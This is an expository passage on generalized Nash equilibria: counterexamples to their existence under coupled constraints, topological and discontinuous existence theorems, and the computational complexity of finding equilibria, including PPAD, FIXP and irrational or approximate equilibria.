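Suppose two players choose numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $[0,1]$, where player 1 must choose at least $x_2 + 1/2$ and player 2 must choose at least $x_1$. Together the constraints require $x_1 \ge x_1 + 1/2$, so no profile satisfies both, and no equilibrium exists whatever the payoffs. This game violates the condition that every player always has an allowed response, because player 1 has none when $x_2 > 1/2$. If the players could choose any nonnegative number, each would always have a response, but the strategy sets would not be compact and there would still be no allowed profile.

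A game can also have no equilibrium when many profiles are allowed. In an example from Jordan and Kamgarpour, each player chooses a number and wants it to be small. Player 1 may choose anything if $x_2 \ge 1/2$ and has no allowed strategy otherwise, and the same holds for player 2 with respect to $x_1$. The allowed profiles are therefore those with both numbers at least $1/2$. None of them is an equilibrium, because player 1 would drop to 0, which her own constraint permits even though it leaves player 2 with no allowed strategy.

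If both players had to respect both constraints, neither could go below $1/2$, and $(1/2, 1/2)$ would be an equilibrium.

### Gaps and unlimited choices

Without convexity, best responses can jump over the point where an equilibrium would be. Suppose player 1 runs a plant that can operate at any level in $[0, 1/4]$ or $[3/4, 1]$ but not in between. She wants to operate at $1 - x_2$, with payoff $-(x_1 + x_2 - 1)^2$, and player 2 again wants to match her. Without the gap, $(1/2, 1/2)$ would be the only equilibrium. But player 1 now chooses at least $3/4$ when $x_2 < 1/2$ and at most $1/4$ when $x_2 > 1/2$. At $x_2 = 1/2$ both $1/4$ and $3/4$ are best, but neither matches $x_2$, so no equilibrium exists.

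An equilibrium can also fail to exist on a convex strategy set if a payoff is not quasiconcave. Suppose player 1 can choose any point in $[0,1]$ and wants to be as far from $x_2$ as possible. She always chooses an endpoint. Player 2 then moves to the same endpoint, and player 1 prefers the other one. In both games player 1 has exactly two best responses to $x_2 = 1/2$, and a set of two points is not contractible.

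To show that an equilibrium may not exist without compactness, Blagojević and Schütte use a game in which two players each name a natural number. The higher number earns 1 and the lower one 0, while a tie earns both players $1/2$. A player who does not have the higher number can always gain by naming a number larger than the opponent's, so there is no equilibrium. If the numbers could not exceed 100, both players would name 100 in equilibrium.

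### A shared constraint with a hole in its region

Rosen's theorem needs a set of allowed profiles that is convex in all strategies together. Is it enough that the set is convex for each player separately, when the others' strategies are fixed? A game with three players, constructed for the purpose, shows that it is not. The players choose $x$, $y$ and $z$ in $[0,1]$ and share the constraint

$$S = x + y + z - xy - yz - zx \ge 0.9.$$

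Their payoffs, in the same order, are

$$(z-y)\,x, \qquad (x-z)\,y, \qquad (y-x)\,z.$$

Each player's payoff and $S$ are linear in that player's own number, so every feasible response set is an interval, possibly empty.

The constraint has a simple interpretation. Suppose each player picks one of two actions at random, and $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the probabilities of picking the first. Since

$$S = 1 - xyz - (1-x)(1-y)(1-z),$$

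$S$ is the probability that the three do not all pick the same action. The constraint limits the probability of unanimity to 10 per cent.

To prove that there is no equilibrium, we need the slopes of $S$ in each player's number:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x} = 1-y-z, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial y} = 1-x-z, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial z} = 1-x-y.$$

In equilibrium, a player who would gain by moving her number in some direction must be unable to do so. Either the number is already at that end of $[0,1]$, or the constraint binds and the move would lower $S$.

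Suppose first that $x < y \le z$.

- Player 2's payoff has slope $x - z < 0$, so she wants a smaller $y$. Since $y > x \ge 0$, she is not at the end of the interval, and a smaller $y$ must lower $S$. Hence $1 - x - z > 0$, or $x + z < 1$.
- Player 3's payoff has slope $y - x > 0$, so she wants a larger $z$. Since $x + z < 1$, $z$ is below 1, and a larger $z$ must lower $S$. Hence $1 - x - y < 0$, or $x + y > 1$.

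But $y \le z$ gives $x + y \le x + z < 1$, a contradiction.

Now suppose $x > y \ge z$. Player 2 wants a larger $y$, and $y < x \le 1$, so a larger $y$ must lower $S$, which means $x + z > 1$. Since $x \le 1$, this gives $z > 0$. Player 3 wants a smaller $z$, so a smaller $z$ must lower $S$, which means $x + y < 1$. But $y \ge z$ gives $x + y \ge x + z > 1$, again a contradiction.

The game stays the same if $x$ becomes $y$, $y$ becomes $z$ and $z$ becomes $x$. Rotating the two cases in this way covers every other ordering, including those with two equal numbers. If all three equal some $t$, then $S = 3t(1-t) \le 3/4$, which violates the constraint.

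The geometry explains the result. The allowed region excludes the whole diagonal $x = y = z$ of the cube, but contains a closed path around it that runs along six edges of the cube:

$$(1,0,0) \to (1,1,0) \to (0,1,0) \to (0,1,1) \to (0,0,1) \to (1,0,1) \to (1,0,0).$$

On each of these edges, one player chooses 0 and another chooses 1, so unanimity is impossible and $S = 1$. The region is a ring around the diagonal and is not contractible. At each corner on the path, exactly one player gains by moving, and her best move leads to the next corner.

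If the constraint is $S \ge 0.7$, the hole closes. The centre of the cube, where $S = 3/4$, is allowed, and it is an equilibrium because every payoff has slope zero there.

### Constraints that are concave in each player's strategy

Jordan and Kamgarpour prove, in a paper revised in February 2026, that an extra condition is enough to exclude such cases. Suppose each player chooses one number from an interval, and a profile is allowed if it satisfies finitely many shared constraints $c_j(x) \ge \alpha_j$. At least one profile is allowed. Each payoff is continuous and concave in the player's own number. Each $c_j$ is continuously differentiable and concave in each player's number separately.

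The extra condition is on the constraints that bind at an allowed profile, meaning those with $c_j(x) = \alpha_j$. For each player $i$, the slopes $\partial c_j / \partial x_i$ of these constraints must be all positive or all negative, so that she can raise every binding $c_j$ at a positive rate by changing her number in one direction. This is a version of the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition from optimization theory, applied player by player. With this condition added, a generalized Nash equilibrium exists.

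The ring violates this condition. Take $y + z = 1$ and $yz = 0.1$, which gives about 0.89 and 0.11. Then

$$S = x(1-y-z) + y + z - yz = 0.9$$

for every $x$. The constraint binds, and its slope in $x$ is zero. Player 1 may choose anything in $[0,1]$, but she can lose half of her options after a tiny change. If $y + z = 1 - \varepsilon$ and $yz = 0.1 - \varepsilon/2$, the constraint becomes $x \ge 1/2$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Lower semicontinuity fails here much as it did in the two-player game with the jump.

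The proof looks for an equilibrium inside one connected piece of the allowed region. With two players, the piece shrinks to a point in two stages:

1. Keep $x_1$ fixed and slide $x_2$ to the midpoint of the interval of numbers allowed against $x_1$. Because this interval is convex, the slide stays inside the piece. At the end, every profile lies on the curve of midpoints.
2. Move along this curve until $x_1$ is in the middle of its range.

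The extra condition makes the intervals vary continuously with $x_1$, so the curve has no breaks and the piece is contractible.

The next step is to construct a best-response function that stays inside the piece. The players respond one after another, because the resulting profile might not be allowed if they all responded at once. Subtracting a small term $\varepsilon x_i^2$ from each payoff makes every best response unique and continuous. One full round of responses is then a continuous function from the piece to itself, and it has a fixed point. Each player's turn changes only her own number, so at the fixed point no number changes during the round, and everyone is already playing a best response. As $\varepsilon$ falls to 0, a limit of these fixed points is an equilibrium of the original game.

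Jordan and Kamgarpour illustrate the condition with two regions in the unit square. The first consists of the profiles with

$$(x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12) \ge 0,$$

which form two smaller squares that touch at $(1/2, 1/2)$. At that point both slopes are zero. Player 2 may choose anything there, but only numbers up to $1/2$ when $x_1$ is slightly smaller, so her best response can jump.

Even so, every game on this region with continuous payoffs that are concave in the player's own number has an equilibrium, so the extra condition is sufficient but not necessary. Each small square on its own gives an ordinary game, which has an equilibrium. Any equilibrium of a small game is also an equilibrium of the whole game, except possibly $(1/2, 1/2)$, where a player may prefer to cross into the other square. (If she preferred to cross from any other point, concavity would make $1/2$ better than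 her current number, and $1/2$ is already available to her in the small game.) If both small games have only the equilibrium $(1/2, 1/2)$, then no player gains by moving up or down from it, so it is an equilibrium of the whole game.

The second region, where $(x_1 - 1/2)(x_2 - 1/2)$ lies between $1/111$ and $1/11$, consists of two curved bands in opposite corners of the square. Debreu's theorem does not apply because player 2 has no allowed response to $x_1 = 1/2$, and Rosen's does not apply because the region is not convex. The extra condition holds because only one constraint can bind at a time and its slopes are never zero. The proof applies to each band separately, so every such game on this region has at least two equilibria.

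However, neither theorem generalizes the other. Rosen's theorem covers the disc $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1$ because it is convex. If the constraint is written as $1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2 \ge 0$, it binds at $(1,0)$, but its partial derivative with respect to $x_2$ is zero there, which violates the extra condition.

Jordan and Kamgarpour state their result for strategies with any number of coordinates, but it can fail with two. Let two players each choose a point in the unit disc, subject to the shared constraint $x_1 \cdot x_2 \ge 0.9$. Let $R$ rotate a point by a quarter turn anticlockwise, and let the payoffs be $x_1 \cdot Rx_2$ and $x_2 \cdot Rx_1$. The constraint is linear in each player's point, and either player can raise $x_1 \cdot x_2$ by moving in the direction of the other's point, so all the stated assumptions hold. But each player wants to be as far anticlockwise of the other as the constraint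 allows. In equilibrium both would be on the edge of the disc, each about 26 degrees ahead of the other, which is impossible. The allowed region is again a ring, because the two players can move around the circle together but cannot leave it. The second stage of the contraction fails because it needs the middle of the region to belong to the region, which is true of a range of numbers but not of a ring.

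### Existence without convexity

Topology offers another way to weaken the conditions. The 2025 theorem of Blagojević and Schütte asks only that each player's strategies form a metric space, so the strategies may be functions, and convex combinations need not make sense. It has three conditions:

- The set of all profiles is compact and acyclic, and it has no infinitely fine irregularities. (Formally, it is an absolute neighbourhood retract.)
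- The feasible response sets are nonempty and compact, and they vary continuously, which includes lower semicontinuity.
- The payoffs are continuous, and the best responses to every profile form an acyclic set.

Whether a set is acyclic depends on the coefficients used to compute its homology. For example, real projective spaces of positive even dimension are acyclic with rational coefficients, although they are not contractible. The theorem requires only a single choice of coefficients for which all the sets are acyclic.

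The main application is to games whose strategies are functions. In the gas network, for example, differential equations link each company's plan to the pressure in the pipes. The strategy sets are infinite-dimensional, so bounded closed sets need not be compact in the usual sense. Blagojević and Schütte use the weak topology, a looser notion of convergence in which suitable bounded, closed, convex sets are compact. For such sets, the theorem applies if the payoffs are continuous and quasiconcave in the player's own strategy, and the constraints are convex and continuous in the weak topology. *State constrained convex Nash equilibrium problems coupled with linear hyperbolic PDEs* (2026) treats players linked by equations of the kind that describe waves. It proves that an equilibrium exists using constraints with a closed, convex graph, an approach closer to Rosen's.

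Blagojević and Schütte also give a version for shared constraints, which follows Rosen's proof but replaces convex sets with acyclic ones. The set $C$ of allowed profiles must be acyclic, and so must the set of profiles in $C$ that maximize the sum of the players' payoffs from changing strategy alone. The ring is not acyclic, so this version rightly does not apply to it. But their claim that the main theorem includes all known existence results as special cases is too strong. Neither of their theorems applies directly to the two curved bands, because the region is disconnected and some choices leave the other player without a response.

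In ordinary games, an equilibrium can be guaranteed even when strategy sets are disconnected. Tesfatsion (1975), in *Pure Strategy Nash Equilibrium Points and the Lefschetz Fixed Point Theorem*, requires the sets of best responses to be acyclic, but not the strategy sets. Instead, the Lefschetz number of the best-response correspondence, the integer from the proof of Debreu's fixed-point theorem, must be nonzero.

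Suppose two firms each choose a low output in $[0,1/4]$ or a high output in $[3/4,1]$. The profiles form four separate squares. If each firm's best responses vary continuously and do not jump between levels within a square, the Lefschetz number is the number of squares that best responses map into themselves. If both firms respond to low output with low output, the square where both outputs are low maps into itself and so contains an equilibrium. If instead firm 1 matches firm 2's level and firm 2 chooses the opposite of firm 1's, no square maps into itself, so the Lefschetz number is zero and there is no equilibrium.

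Tesfatsion presents this as the first use of a Lefschetz theorem in economics or game theory. She also suggests using a related integer, the Nielsen number, which gives a lower bound on the number of equilibria in some games. The 2025 theorem extends her approach to coupled constraints, but only when the set of profiles is acyclic, so the set cannot consist of separate pieces.

An equilibrium can also exist without convexity when there are very many players. Bhowmik and Yannelis prove existence for a continuum of players whose strategy sets and constraints need not be convex, because adding up many small choices has a convexifying effect. In the example of the plant with the gap, suppose a continuum of identical owners replaces the single owner, and player 2 matches their average. At $x_2 = 1/2$, each owner is indifferent between $1/4$ and $3/4$. If half of them choose each level, the average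 is $1/2$, which restores the equilibrium that the gap had removed.

### Discontinuous constraints and preferences

Payoffs often jump in economic models. When two shops sell the same good, the one with the lower price may win all the customers, so a tiny price cut can change its profit abruptly. According to *Existence of Walrasian Equilibria with Discontinuous, Non-Ordered, Interdependent and Price-dependent Preferences* (He and Yannelis, 2015), price competition and auctions motivated the first existence theorems for discontinuous payoffs, which Dasgupta and Maskin published in 1986 and Philip Reny in 1999.

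Some jumps are harmless because they do not affect how a player ranks her options. Suppose a player with payoff $x_1$ also receives a bonus of 1 when $x_1$ exceeds $1/2$. Her payoff jumps, but she still prefers larger values of $x_1$, so the continuous payoff $x_1$ describes her choices equally well. Payoffs are called pseudo-continuous when, roughly, strict rankings survive small changes. Jacqueline Morgan and Vincenzo Scalzo proved that such payoffs can replace continuous ones in the convex version of Debreu's theorem. *Remarks on Pseudo-continuity* (2022) derives their result from the theorem for continuous payoffs.

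He and Yannelis allow jumps that do change the ranking, in constraints as well as preferences. As in the theorem of Shafer and Sonnenschein, players need not have payoff functions. At a profile $x$, call the allowed strategies that player $i$ prefers to $x_i$ her improvements. The main condition, the continuous inclusion property, requires that whenever player $i$ has an improvement at $x$, some correspondence assigns to every profile near $x$ a nonempty set of her improvements at that profile. The convex hulls of these sets must form a closed graph. So some improvements must persist when the profile changes slightly, but others may vanish. The feasible response sets must also be nonempty and convex with a closed graph, and $x_i$ must never be a weighted average of improvements on it.

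The existence proof combines the local correspondences into a single correspondence for each player, with a closed graph and convex values. Where a player has no improvement, its value is her whole feasible response set. An extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite dimensions gives a fixed point. If a player had an improvement at this point, her strategy would be a weighted average of improvements on itself, which the last condition forbids.

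The game in which player 1 suddenly loses her options violates the continuous inclusion property. At $x_2 = 1/2$ and $x_1 < 1$, every larger number is an improvement for her. When $x_2$ is just above $1/2$, only 0 is allowed, so she has no improvement. If she preferred smaller numbers instead, 0 would remain an improvement on any positive $x_1$, so the property would hold even though her constraint would still not be lower semicontinuous.

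He and Yannelis apply their theorem to markets without Arrow and Debreu's assumption that everyone owns some of every good. In the earlier economy, both consumers have utility $\sqrt{ab}$ and each owns one unit of a different good. When good 1 is free, its owner cannot raise her utility above zero, so she has no improvements and the continuous inclusion property holds trivially. When good 1 has a positive price, she has some income. Any improvement can then be scaled down slightly so that it costs less than her income but is still better than what she has, and it remains an improvement after small changes. The theorem therefore covers this economy, unlike Arrow and Debreu's two theorems, provided that the consumption sets are compact, though they may be very large.

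It also excludes Border's economy, which has no equilibrium. Consumer 1 owns one unit of good 1 and gets utility $a + b$ from the bundle $(a, b)$. If good 1 is free, she can afford $(2, 0)$, which she prefers to $(1.5, 0)$. If good 1 has a tiny positive price, her utility can be at most 1, so she can afford nothing better than $(1.5, 0)$. *Existence of Walrasian equilibria with discontinuous, non-ordered, interdependent preferences, without free disposal* (Podczeck and Yannelis, 2024) extends this work to infinitely many commodities and to economies where nobody can discard unwanted goods for free.

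Another approach is to smooth the constraints slightly. *Equilibrium existence results for a class of discontinuous games* (Patriche, 2013) gives an example in which the options are $[2-x, 2]$ for $x < 1$ and $[1,2]$ for $x > 1$, but only $\{4\}$ at $x = 1$. Patriche widens each set by a small amount, keeps the part that lies in $[1,2]$, and closes the graph. This removes the jump at $x = 1$ and makes the result lower semicontinuous. If this works for every small amount of widening, a fixed point exists, but it may be only a limit of allowed combinations. At $x = 1$ it could lie in $[1,2]$, although the original rule allows only 4. Patriche applies the method to games in which each player has several objectives. It does not help in the game where player 1 loses every option except 0, because widening $\{0\}$ slightly still leaves no options near 1.

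A player may also be able to choose continuously from a set of options that changes abruptly. Patriche (2013), in *Fixed Point Theorems and Applications in Theory of Games*, gives the example of the options $[0,2]$ for $x < 2$, $[-2,0]$ at $x = 2$ and $(0,2]$ for $x > 2$. Choosing 0 up to $x = 2$ and $x - 2$ beyond it is continuous and always allowed. One of her theorems uses continuous choices from a player's improvements, so preferences need not be continuous, though the constraints must still be lower semicontinuous. The theorem also requires the profiles at which a player has an improvement to form a simplex, such as a triangle. This excludes many familiar games, because with continuous payoffs and constraints those profiles form an open set, whereas a simplex contains its boundary.

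## Stating the search for an equilibrium as a computational problem

The existence theorems guarantee an equilibrium but give no practical way to find one. To ask how hard the search is, one must specify the input, what counts as an answer, and which other problems to compare the search with. The usual standard for efficiency is polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

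### Why NP-completeness does not fit

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

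NP-hardness (being at least as hard as every problem in NP) is a suitable measure of difficulty for games that may have no equilibrium. For example, any Boolean formula can be turned into a game in which each variable has a player who chooses 0 for false or 1 for true, the shared constraint is that the formula is true, and all payoffs are constant. Every allowed profile is then an equilibrium, so the game has an equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Requiring a particular kind of equilibrium can also make the problem NP-hard. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, notes that in a two-player game it is NP-hard to find the Nash equilibrium that is best for one of the players.

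When a theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, the remaining problem is to find one. A search problem is total if every input has at least one solution. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, presents Nimrod Megiddo's argument that a total search problem is very unlikely to be NP-complete if its solutions are easy to check. Suppose every formula could be translated into a game so that one could tell from any equilibrium whether the formula is satisfiable. The game for an unsatisfiable formula would still have an equilibrium, which would be a short, checkable proof that no assignment satisfies the formula. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have such a proof, which complexity theorists consider almost as unlikely as a polynomial-time method for all of NP.

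### PPAD and the end of a line

Goldberg illustrates total search with a maze that has a single entrance. The task is to find either a dead end or a fork. One of these always exists, because a path that never forks must eventually stop.

The input to the End-of-a-Line problem consists of two Boolean circuits, $S$ and $P$, which are lists of elementary logical operations. They define a directed graph whose nodes are all strings of $n$ zeros and ones. For each node, $S$ computes a candidate successor and $P$ computes a candidate predecessor. An arrow runs from $v$ to $w$ if $S(v) = w$ and $P(w) = v$. Each node therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated nodes. The string of all zeros is the start of a path, and the task is to find any other node at which a path starts or ends. Such a node exists because every path has two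 ends.

For $n = 2$, the circuits might produce the path $00 \to 01 \to 11$ and leave $10$ isolated, so the answer is $11$. For $n = 300$, the graph has about $10^{90}$ nodes, although the two circuits may still be small. One can follow the path from the start, but it may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for all circuits.

A reduction from problem $X$ to problem $Y$ is a pair of polynomial-time procedures. The first turns each input of $X$ into an input of $Y$, and the second turns any solution of the new input into a solution of the original. A fast method for $Y$ therefore gives one for $X$. The class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in the early 1990s, contains the total search problems that reduce to End-of-a-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-a-Line reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding an approximate fixed point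 of a Brouwer function is PPAD-complete even in two dimensions.

A polynomial-time method for one PPAD-hard problem would therefore solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, as Goldberg acknowledges. If P equals NP, all PPAD problems are easy, but they might also be easy if P and NP differ. The main reason to believe that PPAD-hard problems are difficult is that End-of-a-Line allows arbitrary circuits, which seem to resist analysis. A 1989 proof also shows that any method that only evaluates a Brouwer function at chosen points needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case, but a method that examines the function's formula could be faster.

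*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. There had been reason to hope for a polynomial-time method, because a two-player game with rational payoffs has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. This is because the probabilities solve a system of linear equations once one knows which actions each player uses. A method that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964 finds such an equilibrium by following a path, but the path can be exponentially long.

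The problem remains PPAD-complete if players may fall short of their best payoff by up to $n^{-c}$, where $n$ is the number of actions and $c$ is any positive constant. For a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$ and payoffs between 0 and 1, one method takes about $n^{\log n/\varepsilon^2}$ steps, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. Since ordinary games are a special case, finding a generalized Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard whenever the allowed inputs include all two-player games.

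### Giving the game to a computer

For a finite two-player game, the input is two tables of payoffs. When strategies are continuous, the input must include a finite description of each payoff function. This can be a polynomial written out term by term, or an arithmetic circuit, which is a list of operations such as addition, multiplication and taking a maximum. Many methods also need the slopes of the payoffs, so the input may include circuits for those.

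The simplest coupled constraints are linear inequalities of the form

$$A_i x_i \le b_i(x_{-i}),$$

where $A_i$ is a fixed table of numbers and a circuit computes the right side from the others' strategies. In the game whose equilibrium is $(2/3, 2/3)$, player 1's constraint has this form, with $A_1 = 1$ and $b_1(x_2) = 1 - x_2/2$.

For more general convex sets, the input can include a separation oracle. Given a point $z$, a strong separation oracle either confirms that $z$ belongs to the set or returns a direction $a$ such that $a \cdot y \le a \cdot z$ for every $y$ in the set. For the unit disc and the point $z = (1,1)$, it could return $a = (1,1)$, because $a \cdot z = 2$ and $a \cdot y$ is at most $\sqrt 2$ on the disc.

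Requiring an exact answer can be too demanding. Suppose a player's upper limit is $\sqrt{d_1} + \dots + \sqrt{d_m}$ for given whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_m$. Deciding exactly whether a whole number $k$ is within the limit means comparing $k$ with a sum of square roots. Yannakakis reports that researchers had tried since the 1970s to show that this comparison is in NP and had not succeeded by 2008. However, the roots are easy to compute to any reasonable number of digits, which is enough for a weak separation oracle. This oracle also receives a tolerance $\delta > 0$. It either reports that $z$ is within $\delta$ of the set or returns a direction $a$, whose largest coordinate has size 1, such that $a \cdot (y - z) \le \delta$ for every $y$ at least $\delta$ inside the set.

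### When nobody can check the hypotheses

The existence theorems assume that payoffs are continuous and concave, but a computer cannot confirm this by testing a payoff circuit at infinitely many points. If a payoff is not concave, the game may have no equilibrium, so the search problem is no longer total.

One solution is to state a promise problem, which is defined only for inputs that satisfy the hypotheses. In *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization*, Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2021) use the promise that a circuit never divides by zero or leaves its domain. If an input breaks the promise, an algorithm may return anything.

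The alternative is to accept a proof of violation as an answer. Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022), in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, define the search for an equilibrium under a convex shared constraint in this way. Besides an approximate equilibrium, they accept any of the following:

- two profiles between which a payoff changes faster than a stated rate $L$;
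- two strategies of one player and a mixture of them whose payoff is too low for a concave function;
- a proof that the set of allowed profiles is too small to contain a ball of a stated radius.

The payoff $x_1^2$, for example, is 0 at strategy 0 and 1 at strategy 1, but only $1/4$ at the strategy halfway between them, where concavity requires at least $1/2$. Anyone can check this violation with a little arithmetic. A method doesn't have to decide whether the whole payoff function is concave, because an approximate equilibrium is a valid answer even if the game is not concave.

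Papadimitriou and colleagues combine the two solutions. If a general circuit computes the payoffs, they treat concavity and the correctness of the slopes as promises. They prove that the resulting problem is PPAD-complete. It remains PPAD-hard without coupled constraints, even if the payoffs are polynomials of bounded degree and every player always has exactly one best response.

### An equilibrium that cannot be written down

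Even when every number in the description of a game is rational, the only equilibrium may be irrational. Let player 1 choose $x_1$ in $[0,1]$ and prefer larger numbers, subject to the player-specific constraint

$$x_1 x_2 \le \tfrac12.$$

Let player 2 choose $x_2$ in $[1/2, 1]$ and try to match player 1, with payoff $-(x_2 - x_1)^2$. The convex version of Debreu's theorem applies, so an equilibrium exists.

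Player 1 always chooses the largest number she may, $1/(2x_2)$, which lies between $1/2$ and 1. Player 2 can therefore match it exactly, so $x_1 = x_2$. Together these conditions give $x_1^2 = 1/2$, and the only equilibrium is

$$x_1 = x_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt2} = 0.70710678\ldots$$

No computer can print all the digits of the exact equilibrium. The profile $(0.7071,\ 0.7071)$ is allowed, since the product is slightly less than $1/2$. Player 2 matches player 1 exactly, and player 1 could increase their number only to $1/1.4142 \approx 0.707114$, for a gain of about 0.000014.

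The equilibrium is irrational because player 2's choice multiplies player 1's. In the form $A_1 x_1 \le b_1$, the coefficient $A_1$ is $x_2$, which is not fixed. If the constraint is instead $x_1 \le 3/2 - x_2$, the limit on $x_1$ still falls from 1 to $1/2$ as $x_2$ rises from $1/2$ to 1, but it falls linearly, and player 2 affects only the right side. The equilibrium is then $x_1 = x_2 = 3/4$.

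Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved in 2024 that a large class of games has rational equilibria and that finding one exactly is in PPAD. In these games, the tables $A_i$ are fixed, every player always has an allowed response, and circuits that do not multiply or divide variables compute the right sides and the slopes of the concave payoffs. Quadratic payoffs such as player 2's qualify because their slopes are linear. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) also attributes the exact rational solutions to the restriction that rivals affect only the right side.

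The guarantee also depends on convexity. In *When do Mixed-Integer Games Admit Rational Equilibria?*, Duguet, Harks and colleagues (2026) study games with linear constraints in which some choices must be whole numbers. Even when each player's payoff is linear in her own strategy, such a game can have only irrational equilibria if the constraints depend on rivals' strategies. If they don't, a game with these payoffs has a rational equilibrium whenever it has an equilibrium at all.

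A consumer's budget involves the same multiplication as the example, because the quantities she buys are multiplied by prices that other players set. Chen and colleagues point out that some exchange economies have no rational equilibrium. In some markets, a change of variables removes the multiplication. If a consumer chooses how much money to spend on each good instead of how many units to buy, her budget only requires her total spending not to exceed her income. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use this substitution to find exact equilibria in markets that have rational ones.

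### Approximate equilibria

When an exact equilibrium may be irrational, one can ask for an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, an allowed profile from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by an allowed deviation. The input includes $\varepsilon$ written out in digits, so a polynomial-time method must handle $\varepsilon = 10^{-100}$ in far fewer than $10^{100}$ steps.

This tolerance applies only to payoffs. If a constraint allowed a player only the number $1/\sqrt2$, no profile with rational strategies would be allowed, however large $\varepsilon$ was. Papadimitriou and colleagues note that with a weak separation oracle there are games in which no $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium has a finite binary form. They therefore add a tolerance $\eta$ for the shared constraint $C$. Let $C_{\eta}$ be the set of points within distance $\eta$ of $C$, and let $C_{-\eta}$ be the set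 of points whose surrounding ball of radius $\eta$ lies entirely in $C$. A profile $x^*$ in $C_\eta$ is an $(\varepsilon, \eta)$-approximate equilibrium if, for every player $i$,

$$u_i(x^*) \ge u_i(y_i, x_{-i}^*) - \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever } (y_i, x_{-i}^*) \in C_{-\eta}.$$

The profile may therefore violate the constraint slightly, but only deviations that satisfy it with some margin count. For the two tenants who share an internet line, $(0.505, 0.505)$ qualifies with $\eta = 0.01$, although together they exceed the line's capacity by 1 per cent.

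The definition can admit unsuitable profiles even in simple cases, although Papadimitriou and colleagues say that $\eta$ can be so small that it matters only in "very pathological instances". In the tenants' game, $(0,0)$ is an $(\varepsilon,\eta)$-approximate equilibrium for every positive $\eta$. When one tenant uses nothing, every allowed choice of the other gives a profile on the edge of $C$, so no deviation counts, even though either tenant could take the whole line and gain 1. With a strong separation oracle one can set $\eta = 0$, which restores the ordinary definition and excludes $(0,0)$.

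### Almost an equilibrium, or near one

An approximate equilibrium need not be close to an exact one. For a function $F$, a weak $\varepsilon$-approximate fixed point is a point that $F$ moves by less than $\varepsilon$, while a strong one lies within $\varepsilon$ of an exact fixed point. *Strong Approximations and Irrationality in Financial Networks with Financial Derivatives* (2021) defines both and explains that they are called weak and strong because, under a mild continuity condition, a sufficiently accurate strong approximation is also a weak one. In a Nash equilibrium problem, the weak kind corresponds to an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium.

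Under coupled constraints, a point near an equilibrium may also be infeasible. In the example, $(0.70711,\ 0.70711)$ is closer to the equilibrium than $(0.7071,\ 0.7071)$, but the product of its coordinates exceeds $1/2$, so it is not an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium for any $\varepsilon$.

An approximate equilibrium, however, can be far from every exact one. Yannakakis describes three-player games of size proportional to $n$ that have a profile at distance almost 1 from every exact equilibrium, although no player can gain more than about $2^{-2^n}$ by deviating from it (the exponent $n$ is correct up to a constant factor). Excluding such a profile by making $\varepsilon$ smaller would require writing $\varepsilon$ with exponentially many digits.

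A one-player game shows how such tiny numbers arise. The player chooses $x$ in $[0,1]$ and receives payoff $cx$, where a circuit computes $c$. A short circuit can produce a number of size $2^{-2^{100}}$ by starting with $1/2$ and squaring a hundred times. If $c$ is that small, every $x$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium for any $\varepsilon$ one could write out in full. But the exact equilibrium is 1 if $c$ is positive and 0 if $c$ is negative, so finding a point less than $1/2$ away from it reveals the sign of $c$.

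Finding the sign of a number that a circuit computes is a well-known hard problem. According to Yannakakis, both this problem and the comparison of sums of square roots reduce to estimating, with a guaranteed error below $1/2$, a single probability in a Nash equilibrium of a three-player game. A proof that this estimation is in NP would show that both problems are in NP as well.

### FIXP and concave games

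Kousha Etessami and Yannakakis defined the class FIXP for exact solutions. A problem belongs to FIXP if a polynomial-time algorithm can translate each input into an arithmetic circuit for a continuous function that maps a convex region to itself and whose fixed points give the solutions. The circuit may add, subtract, multiply, divide and take maxima and minima. A solution may be recovered from a fixed point only by selecting coordinates, multiplying them by rational constants and adding rational constants.

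For the game with the equilibrium $1/\sqrt2$, a suitable function is

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \left(\frac{1}{2x_2},\ \max\{\tfrac12,\, x_1\}\right), \qquad x_1 \in [0,1],\ x_2 \in [\tfrac12, 1].$$

This is the game's best-response function, so its only fixed point is the equilibrium. If the limit were $3/2 - x_2$, the first entry would also be $3/2 - x_2$, and the circuit would not need to divide. Restricting FIXP to circuits that multiply only by constants and never divide by variables gives PPAD.

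Finding an exact Nash equilibrium in games with three or more players is FIXP-complete. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues showed in 2021 that this also holds for concave games, in which each player chooses from her own convex set and her payoff is concave in her own strategy. They also showed that finding an exact equilibrium of an Arrow–Debreu market with concave utilities is in FIXP, provided that circuits can compute the slopes of the utilities. According to Yannakakis, the market problem is FIXP-complete if the input gives excess demand as a function of prices. This completeness result is the computational counterpart of Uzawa's equivalence between market equilibria and Brouwer fixed points.

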